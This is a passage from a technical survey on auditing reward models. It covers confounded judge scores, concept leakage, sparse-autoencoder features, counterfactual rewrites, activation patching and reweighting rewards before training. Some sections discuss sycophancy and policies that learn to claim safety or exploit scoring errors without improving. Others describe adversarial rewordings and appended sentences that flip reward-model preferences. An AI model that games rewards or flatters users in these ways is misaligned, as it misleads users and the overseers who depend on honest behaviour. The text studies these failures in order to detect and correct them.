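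One likely source of shared error is a preference for surface features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular AI models. LLM judges with similar biases would agree with one another for the wrong reasons.

A method called CARE tries to separate such influences. It models judges' scores as the result of a hidden quality factor and of confounders, which are other influences, such as length, that affect several judges at once. A simple version with one confounder is

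score from judge j = aⱼ × quality + bⱼ × length + error.

Suppose quality and length are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and every judge has a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and an independent error with variance 0.26. Any two judges' scores then have a correlation of 0.74, which looks like good agreement. But the correlation with true quality is 0.70 for one judge and 0.80 for the average of ten, and it can't rise above 0.81 however many judges the developer adds. Subtracting the effect of length would raise the ten-judge correlation to 0.97.

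The developer cannot always separate the two factors using the scores alone. If all the judges respond to length in the same proportion, as they do here, a model with a single hidden factor fits the scores equally well. To separate the factors, the developer needs judges that differ in how much length affects them, or a direct measurement of length. The developer also needs a reason to call one hidden factor "quality" and the other a confounder. Longer answers may be better because they are more complete, in which case removing the effect of length also removes some real quality.

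Overall quality is a confounder when the claim is about one component. Because of the halo effect, the honesty score an LLM gives an answer may mostly reflect its overall impression of that answer. Suppose the score is 0.9 times overall quality plus 0.3 times a part specific to honesty, plus a small error, and each part has a variance of 1 before weighting. Overall quality then accounts for 81% of the variance in the score, and the honesty-specific part for only 9%. A large weight on that score would mainly show that the reward model favours good answers.

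### Concept leakage

A concept bottleneck reward model predicts scores for named concepts and then calculates the reward from those scores alone. The named concepts fully explain the reward only if the scores carry no other information. But if developers train the whole model to predict preferences, the scores can pick up other information that helps with the prediction, which is called concept leakage.

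Suppose a developer builds a bottleneck with scores for truthfulness and honesty but leaves out conciseness, which the raters also value. With accurate scores for the two concepts, the lowest possible loss is 1.25. But during training, the model may learn to produce H + C as its "honesty" score. The reward is then

0.5 × T + 0.5 × (H + C),

which is exactly model B, with a loss of 1.00. The weight on "honesty" is a stable 0.5. The score even has a correlation of 0.71 with true honesty, which might be enough to convince an auditor that the label is right.

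There are two common ways to measure leakage, and both require independent labels for the concepts:

- Predict the ratings once from the model's concept scores and once from the independent labels, and compare the losses. In the example, the model's scores do better by 0.25.
- Check whether the model's concept scores still predict the ratings among answers with the same independent labels. In the example, the "honesty" score and the rating have a correlation of 0.45 among answers with equal truthfulness and honesty. In terms of conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another once others are known, the leak is 0.16 bits per answer.

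Neither measure is reliable if the independent labels are noisy. A model's honesty score may predict ratings better than a single person's honesty label simply because it measures honesty more accurately. Averaging several people's labels for each answer reduces this problem.

Wang and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's heads to the ratings for each objective, then froze them while training the gate on preferences, so training the gate could not change the honesty score. But the underlying network came from a reward model already trained on preferences, so the heads may still reflect some of what that model learned about preferred answers in general.

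### Features without names

The features of a sparse autoencoder have no names until somebody describes them, so each label is a finding that needs evidence. For their SARM design, Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on internal states from halfway through the layers of a Llama 3 model, using the state at the end of each of 50 million text sequences. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and trained a weight for each feature on preference data.

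They froze the autoencoder's parameters but continued to train the layers below it on preferences. This could change which texts activate a feature, much as leakage changes a concept score. GPT-4o wrote the feature labels after this training, so such a change would not invalidate them, but an auditor couldn't reuse labels written before it.

The published evidence for the labels consists largely of example texts, and some of these don't fit their labels well. One of the three texts given for the "ethical considerations" feature only invites the user to ask more questions. The three for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases, which may be suspicious but is not offensive.

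Zhang and colleagues also picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset and changed its weight. On a second dataset, the rewards for preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while other rewards hardly moved. Changing a weight only affects answers where the feature is active, so this feature is active mainly in the expected kind of answer. It may still detect something narrower than safety, such as the wording of a refusal.

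SARM-4B, the version based on the 8-billion-parameter model, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. It scored 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained autoencoder. The learned features therefore improve accuracy, but they could do so even if their descriptions were wrong.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses existing sparse autoencoders to select the 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Each feature has a direction in the network's internal state, and SparseRM measures how far an answer's state points in each of the 256 directions. A small neural network turns these measurements into a reward, so no feature has a single weight.

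This design also weakens the link between a feature and its label. People label a feature by looking at the few texts that activate it, but SparseRM's measurement is generally nonzero for every text, including those in which the feature is inactive. A label that fits the activating texts may therefore not describe what SparseRM measures.

Liu and colleagues compared the selected directions with random ones. The selected directions predicted 94.4% of comparisons correctly on a safety dataset and 93.6% on a truthfulness dataset, while random directions predicted 93.0% and 90.7%. Selection helped a little, but a reward model can evidently be accurate without meaningful directions, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

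### Do the same features reappear?

A claim about all good models requires comparing a component's weight across models. Rubric items and judge scores are the same in every model, but a new sparse autoencoder may learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features.

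Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on different amounts of data, up to 50 million internal states of a language model, and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. Every feature has two directions, one for detecting it and one for reconstructing the internal state. The researchers matched each feature to one in the reference twice, once with each type of direction. They counted a feature as recovered if both matches gave the same partner and the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, exceeded 0.7 in both.

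The table gives results for two types of autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations, while the standard ReLU type penalises activation in general.

| Internal states used in training | BatchTopK features recovered | ReLU features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 25 to 50 million, the autoencoders reconstructed the internal states almost as well as the reference did, so an auditor who checked only the reconstruction would miss the difference in features. The results look better under a looser criterion, with both methods choosing the same partner for more than 80% of features at 50 million. But partners can have little in common. In one moderately similar pair, one feature's description was about medical topics such as cancer, and the other's was about mathematical expressions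 and code.

The study used language models, not reward models. Its published comparison has no second reference trained on 500 million states, so it doesn't show how high recovery could go. The comparison may also overstate recovery under a new seed, because both features have the same index number in two of the three example pairs, which suggests that the autoencoders started from the same random weights. SARM's autoencoder was trained on about 50 million states, one per text sequence, so its features may be no more reproducible than those in the last row.

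If a feature from one autoencoder does not reappear in another, its weight has no counterpart there. Suppose one autoencoder learns features for truthfulness and honesty, and the reward has a weight of 0.5 on each. A second autoencoder instead learns their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The same reward then has a weight of 0.71 on the sum and 0 on the difference, and neither is a weight on honesty. A range of importance for "the honesty feature" across the two autoencoders would therefore be meaningless.

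The two features' combined contribution is the same in both models, so an auditor can compare that instead. Some evidence indicates that this would work on real features. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that change with the seed fall into groups of directions that do reappear, and that these features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction.

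### One description for many features

Different features can also share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed experts' handwritten descriptions of 722 features from two language models. The experts used 235 distinct descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The description "plural nouns" covered 101 features. On average, a description leaves about as much uncertainty over which feature it refers to as a choice among seven equally likely features.

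These figures may not carry over to reward models. Many of the descriptions are about grammar, and the features come from many layers, whereas SARM's all come from one. McCann expects LLM-written descriptions to overlap even more but did not measure this.

A description can predict when a feature is active without distinguishing it from similar features. In WIMHF, Movva and colleagues checked that descriptions predict activation, but "plural nouns" could pass this check for all 101 features. McCann proposes a stricter test. The tester finds texts that activate one feature but not a similar one, and texts that do the reverse, then asks an LLM to tell the two sets apart using the description. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 50%.

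Reporting a single feature's weight is risky when other features in the reward model share its description. If one "ethical considerations" feature has a positive weight and another has a negative one, an auditor who finds only the first will wrongly conclude that the model rewards ethical content. Summing the contributions of all the features with that description would be less misleading, although the features may still respond to different kinds of text.

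### Rewording an answer

An honesty score should stay about the same when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether rewording could change the preferences of four reward models. The researchers found the words that most affected each score and had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, repeating this until the reward model preferred the other answer. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the reworded pairs from the originals using their sparse features.

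For a Skywork reward model on HH-RLHF, the classifier was right on 94.6% of pairs it had not seen. A classifier that used the network's ordinary internal state was right on only 50.9%, close to guessing. Rewording therefore recognisably changed the pattern of active features, even though it was supposed to keep the meaning the same.

The researchers searched for rewordings that changed a preference, so this does not show how often ordinary rewording does. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, since the main experiment did not compare the successful rewordings with ones that left the preference unchanged. Some features still respond to wording, which a label such as "ethical considerations" would not suggest.

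One of the reworded pairs is the exchange about alcohol from which Oprea and Bâra concluded that their reward model did not depend on isolated keywords. Here, rewording was enough to make a different reward model prefer the answer that expresses gladness about the user's drinking. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the models differ and the reworded better answer has a breezier tone.

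The researchers also changed preferences by adding a sentence to each answer. They ended the better answer with a warning that it might be harmful and the worse one with a statement that it was helpful and safe. A component that responds to such statements measures whether an answer claims to be safe, and a policy can learn to make that claim without becoming safer.

Auditors can run a similar check on rubric items, judge scores and objective heads. They can have several people or LLMs reword each answer and confirm that the meaning is the same. They can then compare how much the honesty score varies across rewordings of one answer with how much it varies across different answers. Large differences between rewordings would act much like random scoring error, which shifts fitted weight from honesty to truthfulness.

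## Do importance scores predict what happens when a component is changed?

People usually read an importance score as a prediction. If honesty has a weight of 0.5, they expect an answer that becomes one point more honest to gain 0.5 in reward, and they expect a policy trained on that reward to become more honest. An auditor can test such predictions by changing something in one of three places:

- In the answer's text. The auditor rewrites an answer to be more honest and scores it again. This tests the whole reward model, including any judge that produces the honesty score.
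- Inside the network. The auditor alters the model's internal activity while it reads an answer. This tests which internal parts the reward depends on.
- In the weights, before training. The developer changes the weight on honesty, trains a policy and examines its answers. Only this tests a claim about the trained policy.

### Rewriting answers twice

The simplest way to estimate how much a reward model rewards honesty is to compare the average rewards of more and less honest answers. In the example, answers with above-average honesty get 1.44 points more than the rest under model A and 1.52 points more under model B. Model A gives no reward for honesty itself, but its difference is almost as large as model B's because honest answers also tend to be truthful.

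Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, estimate how much the reward would change if an answer gained an attribute and stayed the same in every other way. This is the average treatment effect,

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))],

where x is the prompt, y(1) is the answer with the attribute and y(0) is the same answer without it.

Real datasets contain only one of the two versions, so the researchers have GPT-4o write the other. They tell it to change nothing else, but it also corrects typos and tidies formatting. A comparison between the original and the rewrite would credit the attribute with these improvements. The researchers therefore rewrite each answer twice:

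1. Take an answer that has the attribute, such as a positive film review.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite it without the attribute, as a negative review.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the negative review as a positive one.
4. Subtract the reward of the negative rewrite from the reward of the positive rewrite, ignoring the original.
5. For answers that lack the attribute, add it first and then remove it. Average the differences over all answers.

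Both texts in each comparison now come from GPT-4o, so both have clean spelling and the effect of the cleaning cancels out. In one published sample, ArmoRM gave 0.117 to a rough, lower-case answer about first-person shooter games, 0.155 to GPT-4o's longer version, and 0.147 to GPT-4o's shortened version of that longer text. The estimated gain from length falls from 0.038 with a single rewrite to 0.007 with the double rewrite.

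Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else.

They also tested the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much a reward model valued the opening vowel itself, which should be close to zero. As they added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for opening vowels, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison wrongly showed a large effect of length, while the double rewrite's estimate again stayed near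 zero.

On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. For example, the company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct biases in an earlier one, including a bias towards long answers. According to RATE, the new model reduced the length bias by less than the simple comparison suggested, and may have begun to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the length bias reported in reward models may be an artefact of simple comparisons.

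RATE is less reliable for components as closely related as truthfulness and honesty. An LLM asked to make an answer more honest might also correct its facts, and one asked to make it less honest might add false claims. These changes reverse with the direction of rewriting, so they don't cancel. If each one-point change in honesty brought a half-point change in truthfulness with it, RATE would report an effect of 0.5 per point of honesty under model A, where the true effect is 0, and 0.75 under model B, where it is 0.5. An auditor could check for this by scoring both rewrites on every component.

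Removing an attribute also seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for adding attributes but 7.97 for removing them. The paper's own evidence-guided rewriting method scored 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. A poor removal may leave some of the attribute in place or change something else, and either could bias RATE's estimate.

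Some attributes do not apply to every answer. When GPT-4o varied the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the final version asked whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the rewrites is partly subjective, and that an effect on the reward does not show how a policy trained on that reward will behave.

### Rewrites that reverse a preference

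*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) uses rewrites to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. GPT-4o makes the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better on one of 15 attributes at a time. The paper calls an edited answer a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. The share of edits to an attribute that reverse the preference shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute.

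The researchers compared two reward models with the same architecture, only one of which was trained on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. On those comparisons, the model trained on them was most sensitive to harmlessness and related attributes. When GPT-4o made the preferred answers worse, the two models' rankings of the 15 attributes had a correlation of only 0.16 on those comparisons, compared with 0.71 on *HelpSteer2*. The method therefore detected a difference that the researchers had independent reason to expect.

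It also found preferences that a developer would want to correct. For example, one answer was a refusal to help a user bet on dog fights, and the model trained on harmlessness gave this refusal a higher reward after GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added incorrect information. Two larger reward models also preferred some disrespectful edits.

These reversal rates depend on how far apart the two answers were to begin with, so they are not effect sizes. Under model B, lowering an answer's honesty by one point reverses the preference only if the answer was ahead by less than 0.5. An auditor who tests closer pairs will find more reversals with the same reward model. Jiang and colleagues also rewrite each answer only once, so an unintended change can cause a reversal.

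### Swapping activity between answers

Rewriting shows how the reward responds to an answer but not how the network computes it. *reward-lens* compares two ways of finding the internal parts that matter. A language model processes text in layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running total, and the reward model's head converts the total at the final position into the reward:

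reward = w · h₀ + Σ (w · aₗ + w · mₗ) + b.

Here h₀ is the initial representation of the text, aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts in layer l, w is the head's list of weights, and b is a constant. Each product is one part's attribution, and the products plus b equal the reward exactly. The models also rescale the sum of h₀ and the layer outputs before applying the head, and the formula includes this rescaling in w.

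The other method, activation patching, changes one part's output and lets the change affect the rest of the network. While the model processes the preferred answer, the library replaces the part's output with what the same part produced for the rejected answer. The resulting change in reward is the part's patching effect.

The paper applied both methods to a Skywork reward model and to ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers and therefore 64 parts. The table gives the rank correlation between attribution size and patching effect size across the 64 parts.

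| Pair of answers | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A part's attribution therefore did not predict its patching effect, and in Skywork, parts that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other. On the helpfulness pair, the MLPs in Skywork's last three layers had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, counting back from the last layer), but their patching effects were near zero. The largest patching effects were 30.31 and 11.53 for the MLPs in the first two layers, and 6.09 for the first layer's attention.

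A component's importance score need not match the effect of disabling it. Suppose an early layer detects a false claim and a later layer then subtracts 2 points from the reward. Attribution assigns the whole penalty to the later layer and none to the early one. But disabling either layer would remove the penalty, because it depends on both.

This explains why early layers can matter more than their attributions suggest, but not why patching the last layer had so little effect. The paper's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate when a late component is missing. But no layer follows the last MLP, so replacing its output at the final position should change the reward by roughly the difference in its attribution.

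The way the library handles answers of different lengths may be responsible. It replaces activity only at positions that exist in both texts, so if the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's final position keeps its original activity. Patching the last MLP then cannot affect the reward, however important that MLP is. The paper does not give the lengths of the answers it patched, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

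The large early effects are also hard to interpret. Skywork's rewards for preferred and rejected answers differed by an average of 6.4 points on helpfulness, yet patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30 points. Swapping activity between positions that hold different words may have given the later layers a mixture they would not normally receive, just as interventional SHAP can create unusual combinations of component scores. The library includes a check for such activity, but the comparison used ordinary patching.

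The attributions cover about 200 pairs in each of the three categories, and the last MLP had one of the ten largest attributions in at least 192 of them. But patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair, and the comparison between attribution and patching used only one pair per category for each model. These six comparisons are too few to establish how the two methods relate in general.

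The components are also layers, not named qualities such as honesty. When a reward is a weighted sum of named scores, no later layer can respond to a change in one of them, so an attribution of weight times distance from the mean exactly predicts how the reward changes when an auditor changes the score by hand. The result is a reason for caution about attributions inside a neural network, including one that produces an honesty score, but not about attributions over the weighted sum.

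The paper also tested directions in the internal state that represent named concepts. Adding one unit of the confidence direction raised Skywork's reward by 0.77, and one unit of the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. Since confidence and hedging are near opposites, the two directions probably share something their names don't describe.

### Removing a bias from the model

*One Bias After Another* tests whether developers can remove an unwanted preference from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues first collect pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as hedging. They average the network's final internal state over the answers with the trait and over those without it, and the difference between the averages gives a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from every internal state h before the head reads it:

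h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The table shows the effect on one of the five reward models tested, a Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B. The last two rows come from BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks.

| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a concise correct answer to a wrong one | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| Prefers a wordy correct answer to a wrong one | 71.0% | 81.4% |
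| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Corrects a wrong answer when the user suggests the right one | 57.0% | 16.8% |

Removing the length and hedging directions largely corrected those biases. Average accuracy across the five models on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. Removing directions for an answer's position in a list of options also helped some models.

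Sycophancy was different. Removing the direction for agreement with the user made the model less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also much less likely to accept right ones. On a set of mathematics questions, the removal raised another model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89% and lowered its acceptance of right ones from 96% to 28%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with useful information, and they reach a similar conclusion about the models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models.

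A separate test supports the distinction. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect each trait from the model's internal state, removed the direction it used, and trained a second one. For length, the first classifier was almost perfect on four of the five models, and on one of those four the second did little better than guessing. No classifier cleanly separated harmful from helpful agreement, even before a direction was removed.

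Correlation alone can produce entanglement. Suppose the internal state in the example consisted of just the three scores, and a developer found the honesty direction by comparing ordinary answers with high and low honesty. Those answers would also differ in truthfulness, by 0.9 times as much as they differ in honesty. Removing that direction from model B would reduce the weights on both truthfulness and honesty to almost zero. If the developer instead compared answers that differed only in honesty, removing the resulting direction would eliminate the weight on honesty and leave the weight on truthfulness at 0.5.

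The length results also show that a correlation can have the opposite sign from the effect of an intervention. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But when a language model rewrote correct mathematics answers to be two or three times as long, all four reward models became less likely to score them above wrong ones. A developer who relied on the correlations might have added a length penalty and made this problem worse. However, the researchers rewrote each answer only once, so the rewrites may have changed more than length.

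The improvements may make little difference to which answers a reward model selects. On held-out mathematics questions, each model chose the answer it scored highest out of 64. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from the oldest and weakest model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by no more than 0.2 points.

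### Changing the weights before training

The strongest evidence that developers can use named weights to control a policy comes from Gaebler and colleagues. They started with the rewards they had fitted to 89 rubric items, changed the weights on a few items and trained policies on the results. For political lean, for example, the new reward was

fitted reward + (β / 2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score).

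Each score measures how fully an answer argues for one side, and σ is the standard deviation of the fitted reward over the candidate answers. Raising β increases the reward for conservative arguments and decreases it for liberal ones.

For each prompt, the researchers picked the candidate answer with the highest new reward. They fine-tuned Gemma, Qwen or GPT-OSS on these answers, then had the resulting policy answer new prompts. The prompts, candidates and training settings stayed the same, so differences between the policies came from the changed weights or from chance.

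The political questions covered 25 topics. The researchers kept seven of them out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. As β rose, all three models' answers became more conservative, on the held-out topics as well as the others. Gemma and Qwen could be at least as liberal or as conservative as any existing model used for comparison.

For sycophancy, the researchers penalised two items: moving towards the user's opinion and moving away from it to appear independent. They trained the policies to give feedback on poems and mathematical solutions, and measured how much a policy's rating of the same text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. This dependence shrank substantially in all three models, including on written arguments, which were not in the training data. At the stronger penalties it was smaller than in any of the comparison models, but it did not disappear.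 The researchers attribute the remaining dependence partly to errors in the sycophancy scores, which can let a sycophantic answer win.

The third experiment increased the weights on four helpfulness items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult. It used requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe one. The policies became more helpful but also more harmful, including on categories of harmful request that were not in training. Harmfulness rose even though no weight on a harm item had changed, because the more helpful answers were also more harmful.

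In the example, too, training against model A can raise or lower honesty, depending on how truthfulness and honesty vary together in the policy's own answers. Extra weight on honesty can likewise raise or lower truthfulness, so a developer cannot predict these side effects from the weight alone.

Changing the political weights had little side effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some policies more liberal, especially versions of Gemma that the researchers had made strongly conservative. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable. On an instruction-following test, the politically adjusted versions of Gemma generally scored above the original model, while those of Qwen and GPT-OSS scored below their originals. Gaebler and colleagues did not measure most of the other behaviours in the rubric, so reward bias substitution could have gone unnoticed.

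Each setting had only one trained policy, and the confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The main effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because they appeared in three models and grew as the weights changed. Chance could more easily explain a small side effect in one model.

The fixed candidate answers are a more serious limit. The researchers deliberately produced answers that varied in the behaviour of interest, such as one for each possible rating of a poem, then trained the policy to imitate the selected answers. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the policy did not search for new ways to raise its reward, so it had little opportunity to exploit errors in the rubric scores. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether the same weights would work with reinforcement learning.

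### Why control does not validate the fitted weight

A developer can control a policy through a weight even if the weight originally described the preferences poorly. Suppose the developer adds 1 to honesty's weight in model A or model B, then trains a policy by perfect reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the starting policy. With either model, average honesty after training is 1 higher than it would have been without the change. The developer therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the original weight should have been 0 or 0.5.

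Gaebler and colleagues' experiments have the same structure. Gemma's fitted reward had a positive weight on sycophancy, and the researchers overrode it with a penalty. Sycophancy fell, which shows that the penalty worked, but it would probably have worked just as well if the positive weight had been an accident of the sample or of how the items overlapped. At the strongest settings, the researchers selected answers by the targeted scores alone and used the fitted reward only to break ties, so the fitted weights hardly mattered.

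Another of their experiments shows that a reward can be useful because it does not describe the preferences faithfully. The researchers altered more and more of the preferences between job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, until all of them did. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models then made many more stereotyped recommendations, but policies trained with the rubric reward changed little. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently, but it does not record who benefits, so no weight on it can make the reward favour stereotypes.

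This is a good way to keep an unwanted preference out of a policy. But an auditor who read the rubric's weights as a description of the altered preferences would miss their most obvious feature. The comparison with neural reward models may also unfairly favor the rubric, because three-quarters of the rankings used to fit its weights came from other tasks and were unaltered, while the neural models were fine-tuned only on job recommendations.

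A more direct test of Gemma's sycophancy weight would compare a policy trained on the fitted reward with one trained after setting only that weight to zero. The published settings skip this comparison and go straight from the fitted reward to a penalty on two items. If the first policy were more sycophantic over several training runs, that would show that the positive weight affects training. Testing whether Gemma prefers sycophantic answers would require having it choose between answers that differ in sycophancy and little else.

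## Which claims can an auditor make, and what evidence does each need?

"This model rewards honesty" can express four claims, and evidence for one rarely supports another. The table lists, for each claim, a suitable measure, the evidence needed and a result that would refute it.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Evidence required | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the model: its reward rises with honesty | The fitted weight in a weighted sum; otherwise the change in reward when the auditor changes only the honesty score | Tests over the whole range of scores that matter, and independent evidence that the score measures honesty | The reward stays the same or falls |
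| About the preferences: the raters favour honest answers | The weight on honesty with other qualities held fixed, and its confidence interval | Ratings from the people concerned, on answers in which honesty and related qualities come apart | Raters are indifferent between otherwise matched answers, or prefer the less honest one |
| About all good models: each of them rewards honesty | The lowest and highest weight or reliance among models within a stated tolerance | A stated class of models, and the same calculation on resampled data | One model within the tolerance ignores or penalises honesty |
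| About the trained policy: training makes its answers more honest | The change in the honesty of the policy's answers | Several training runs from at least two starting policies, and a measure of honesty that is not part of the reward | The answers are no more honest than before |

### Grading published claims

By these standards, three published claims fare as follows:

- Sprejer and colleagues present their ranking of ten judges as showing what humans value most, but an LLM playing personas supplied the ratings. The ranking also measures the strength of evidence for each judge's effect, not its size, so it does not establish priorities even for that LLM.
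- Gaebler and colleagues' finding that Gemma's fitted reward has a positive weight on sycophancy is sound as a claim about that reward. As a claim that Gemma prefers sycophantic answers, it still needs a confidence interval and comparisons between answers that differ in little else.
- Movva and colleagues give good evidence that LMArena voters choose refusals much less often than other answers of similar length. Their 31-point figure does not show how much of this is due to the refusal itself, because the regression holds only length fixed.

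Research on human preferences for sycophancy shows how such a claim can change as the evidence improves. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They used logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Two of the features were agreement with the user's stated views and agreement with views the user only implied. Their estimated weights had the strongest correlation of any pair, at −0.3, so the researchers reported a combined effect. With the other features held fixed, matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of preference, though its rank varied with the experimental setup.

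That regression gives one average effect for users who were right and users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two groups in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had an LLM grade whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The LLM's grades matched human majority labels in 275 of 299 cases. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is LMArena's former name.

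| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The claim that people reward flattery therefore fits the moral claims on Chatbot Arena but not those in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger when the user is right about a fact than when the user makes an invalid moral claim. These comparisons do not control for other qualities, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were longer or warmer.

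Neither study's preference data could have shown what training would do. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 in two ways. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but this kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two tests used different starting policies and prompts, which is a good reason to test a claim about trained policies in more than one setting.

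### Groups and partial rankings

If an auditor cannot separate truthfulness from honesty, they can still make a claim about the pair. A group Shapley value treats the pair as one player. With conciseness as the only other player, the pair's value is

φ(T and H) = ½ [v(T, H) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(T, H, C) − v(C)].

If truthfulness and honesty are treated as a single player, their joint Shapley value equals their separate values added together when the reward is a weighted sum, but it may not in other models. Suppose an answer earns one point only if it passes checks for truthfulness, honesty and conciseness, and a missing input counts as a fail. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the separate values for truthfulness and honesty add up to 2/3. As a single player, the pair gets 1/2, because the point depends equally on the pair and on conciseness. An auditor should therefore choose the groups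 before seeing the results, and report which groups were used.

Auditors can also leave some inputs unranked. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, rank two inputs only where every model in the Rashomon set agrees on the order. For a given answer, their method has two steps:

1. Find the lowest and highest attribution that each input can have among the good models. Drop any input whose attribution is positive in some and negative in others.
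2. For each remaining pair, find the lowest and highest difference between the sizes of their attributions. Rank the pair only if the same input comes out ahead in every model.

The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some inputs have no fixed position relative to one another. For weighted sums, both steps have an exact solution. If a is a list of multipliers, the combination a·w of the weights ranges over

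a·w* ± √(ε × aᵀΣ⁻¹a),

where w* is the list of best weights, ε is the tolerance and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

In the example, an answer that is one standard deviation above the mean on all three inputs has interventional SHAP values equal to the weights. With a tolerance of 0.05, truthfulness and honesty can each have any value from −0.01 to 1.01, so both drop out of the partial order and only conciseness remains. If the auditor groups truthfulness and honesty, the pair's value exceeds that of conciseness by between 0.18 and 0.82 in every good model. The auditor can then rank the pair above conciseness, but still cannot place either member alone.

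Laberge and colleagues first tried the idea on five neural networks trained on artificial data. The true function treated the first two inputs identically, but four of the networks ranked the second above the first. The fifth, the second most accurate, ranked the first above the second. Averaging the networks' attributions or ranks put the second input on top, while the partial order left the two unranked relative to each other and placed both above a third. The partial order also dropped a fourth input that had no real effect.

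They then tested the method on three real datasets:

- For house prices, they accepted additive models whose error exceeded the best by up to $200. For the cheapest house, the best model counted the missing garage against the price, but some good models did the opposite, so the garage dropped out. For a house worth $466,000, every good model ranked overall quality first.
- For COMPAS, they compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, whose risk score was 6 out of 10, with a 54-year-old white man with three, whose score was 3. In the best model, race accounted for part of the gap. In some models within 2% of the lowest loss, race had the opposite effect. Age was the largest factor in all of them.
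- For census data on income, they considered every random forest made from at least 798 of 1,000 trained trees. The forests agreed on 54% of the statements that a single model would have supported.

The partial orders were informative in all three tests, but the house-price test was easier than a typical reward model would be, because Laberge and colleagues had first removed one input from each highly correlated pair. They expected such pairs to make the models disagree more.

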